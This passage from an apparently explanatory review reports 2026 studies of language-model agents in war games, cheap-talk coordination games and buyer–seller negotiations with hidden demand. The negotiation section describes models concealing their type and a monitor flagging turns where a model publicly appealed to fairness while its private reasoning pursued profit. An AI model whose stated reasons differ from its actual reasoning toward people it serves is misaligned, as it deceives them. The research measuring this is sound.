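| **No war** | 28 | 46 |
| **Total games** | 80 | 80 |

Games with messages had 18 fewer wars, and the entire difference arose in the first period, before either side had read a message. Reading the other side's messages therefore can't have prevented those wars. Later messages could hardly have reduced war further, because even without messages, 28 of the 29 games that were still peaceful after the first period stayed peaceful to the end. With messages, 46 of 47 did.

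Either the prospect of talking or the wording that described it must have changed the first move. A model may predict that peace will last longer if the two sides can talk later, which makes an immediate attack less attractive. It may predict that a rival told about the channel will be more peaceful. Or a prompt that mentions communication may just resemble texts about cooperation. Composing a message is a less likely cause, since the models also filled in a message field when nobody would see it.

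Chupilkin could separate these explanations fairly easily by promising the models a channel and then delivering blank messages, or by letting them exchange messages before their first move, as Khan did with people.

The channel made models more peaceful on average but did not reduce the number that suffered the worst outcome, being attacked while peaceful. Games in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while games in which one side attacked a peaceful rival rose slightly, from 25 to 27.

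The effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5 Mini had nine fewer wars, Google's Gemini eight fewer and GPT-5 one fewer. Anthropic's Sonnet had no wars in either condition.

### Steadier play in small models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) avoid this timing problem in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, because their agents read each other's messages before every move. They tested four small models that anyone can download, each playing ten-round games against a copy of itself. In half of the 19,200 planned pairings, both sides sent one short sentence before each move. Averaged over four kinds of game, the chance that a model changed its action between rounds was 63.8 per cent without messages and 18.9 per cent with them.

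A player can be persistent in this sense without responding well to a rival. In Snowdrift, Lorè and colleagues' version of Chicken, each side gets 3 if both concede and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Two players who fought every round would look perfectly stable but get nothing. If they took turns fighting instead, they would never clash and would average 3 each, even though both would change their action every round. The researchers make the same distinction, so they also report which behavior became persistent.

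In Snowdrift, both sides fought in 25.2 per cent of rounds without messages and 6.4 per cent with them, while both conceded in 48.3 and 75.3 per cent respectively. The average payoff per round was 2.25 without messages and 2.81 with them. The whole gain came from having fewer rounds in which both fought, since every other outcome is worth an average of 3.

The average hides a large difference between models. The clash rates in the table follow from the average payoff of each one.

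| Model in Snowdrift | Changed action, no messages | Changed action, messages | Clashes, no messages | Clashes, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 99.5% | 12.6% | 43.5% | 2.8% |
| **Granite 3.3 8B** | 98.5% | 19.1% | 38.6% | 9.5% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 53.8% | 25.8% | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 42.5% | 30.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Without messages, Qwen and Granite nearly always alternated between the two actions, usually in step with their partners, so both players conceded in one round and clashed in the next. They did this even in a game where one action was better whatever the partner did, so the alternation was hardly strategic. Most of the benefit of messages came from breaking this pattern. For the two models that didn't show it, messages prevented only two or three clashes per hundred rounds.

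It is also doubtful that the models were reading each other's intentions. The instructions told them not to disclose their actions or strategy in the messages, so the messages were not plain announcements. If models had used them to predict when a rival would concede, and then fought, rounds with one fighter and one conceder should have become more common, as they did among Duffy and Feltovich's players. Instead, the share of such rounds fell from 26.6 to 18.3 per cent.

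Messages made the models more likely to choose the cooperative action in all four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating is always the worse choice in a single round. The cooperative action was labelled "A" in every game, so the effect could reflect a preference for joint gains or a bias towards the letter A when the prompt contains friendly text.

Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replaying recorded decisions with the partner's sentence replaced by other text, including unrelated text that began "The sky is blue." For Qwen, the real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and the unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text had a slightly larger effect than the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest real message made almost no difference. But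 when the unrelated text appeared as the partner's own words, all four models were less steady than with the real message, so what a partner seemed to say had some influence.

A second replay gives better evidence that the models compared a partner's message with its previous action. The partner had either cooperated or not in the previous round, and its message then promised either to seek mutual benefit or to put its own score first. In Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 points, relative to the friendly one, if the partner had just cooperated, and lowered it by 24.3 points if the partner had not. The other three models also switched more when the message didn't match the partner's last action, though in some cases only weakly.

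This is a basic form of the conditioning that a reader of signals needs. The experiments did not test whether it protects these models against a dishonest partner, because each model played only copies of itself and none met an opponent that sent friendly messages to exploit a partner that conceded steadily.

### Buyers with something to hide

In the experiments described so far, the models knew each other's payoffs or had no specific secret to protect. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave one side a secret. A buyer and a seller bargained over the number of units and the total price. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and could add messages in ordinary language.

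The seller should settle for a smaller payment if the buyer appears to have low demand, so low-demand buyers want to reveal their type and high-demand buyers want to imitate them. Liang and Xu classified the strategy behind each of the buyer's turns, using the reasoning that the models wrote. In an average negotiation, low-demand buyers signalled their type in 64.7 per cent of turns and high-demand buyers in 21.9 per cent. High-demand buyers imitated the other type in 13.8 per cent of turns, compared with 1.3 per cent for low-demand buyers.

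These rates imply that a claim of weak demand was worth listening to. If an imitation looks exactly like the real thing, a turn in which the buyer presents itself as having low demand comes from a buyer that really does with probability

$$\frac{64.7}{64.7 + 13.8} = 0.82$$

A seller that began with even odds should therefore become fairly confident. This estimate is rough because it treats turns as independent and relies on the models' own accounts of what they were doing.

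The offers support the same conclusion without relying on those accounts. When the buyer made the first offer, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, so most high-demand buyers evidently revealed their type immediately. Sellers that went first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the two types. In theory, they should instead have designed an offer that leads each type to reveal itself.

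High-demand buyers also concealed their demand at the wrong times. Both sides knew how much value each would lose with every extra round. In theory, high-demand buyers should imitate low-demand ones most when they themselves lose a lot from delay, but the models did so least in that case. They still imitated often enough to suggest that they grasped the idea of concealment.

The models also underreacted to the cost of delay when dividing the gains. When delay was much more expensive for the buyer than for the seller, the buyer's theoretical share was 13 per cent, but the models' buyers got 40 per cent. When the costs were reversed, the theoretical share was 91 per cent and the models' buyers got 71 per cent. The buyer's share therefore moved in the predicted direction, but by about 31 percentage points instead of 78, and it stayed much closer to an even split than the theory predicted.

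Liang and Xu also ran negotiations without words, in which the only signals were the numbers in the offers. Removing words changed how the gains were divided, but whether this helped the buyer or the seller depended on the model. The buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while the seller's share rose with Google's two stronger models.

Liang and Xu used a language model to flag turns in which a negotiator appealed to fairness in public while its private reasoning was about its own profit. With Google's models, sellers did this more often than buyers, by 9.3 percentage points, while with Alibaba's Qwen models, buyers did it more often, by 8.7 points. An appeal to fairness can accompany a reasonable offer, so the flag measures a gap between public and private text more than it measures fraud.

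The weakest models sometimes failed to recognise bad deals, and reading the other side accurately would do little to fix that. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations between models in the lowest of three tiers, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, despite instructions to refuse. The strongest models never did this when they played against copies of themselves.

Even a strong model's record can mislead an opponent. As a buyer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91 per cent of the gains against a copy of itself, but 61 per cent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. As a seller, it kept only 27 per cent on average against the other two companies' best models. Much of its apparent toughness as a buyer came from bargaining against a copy that was a weak seller.
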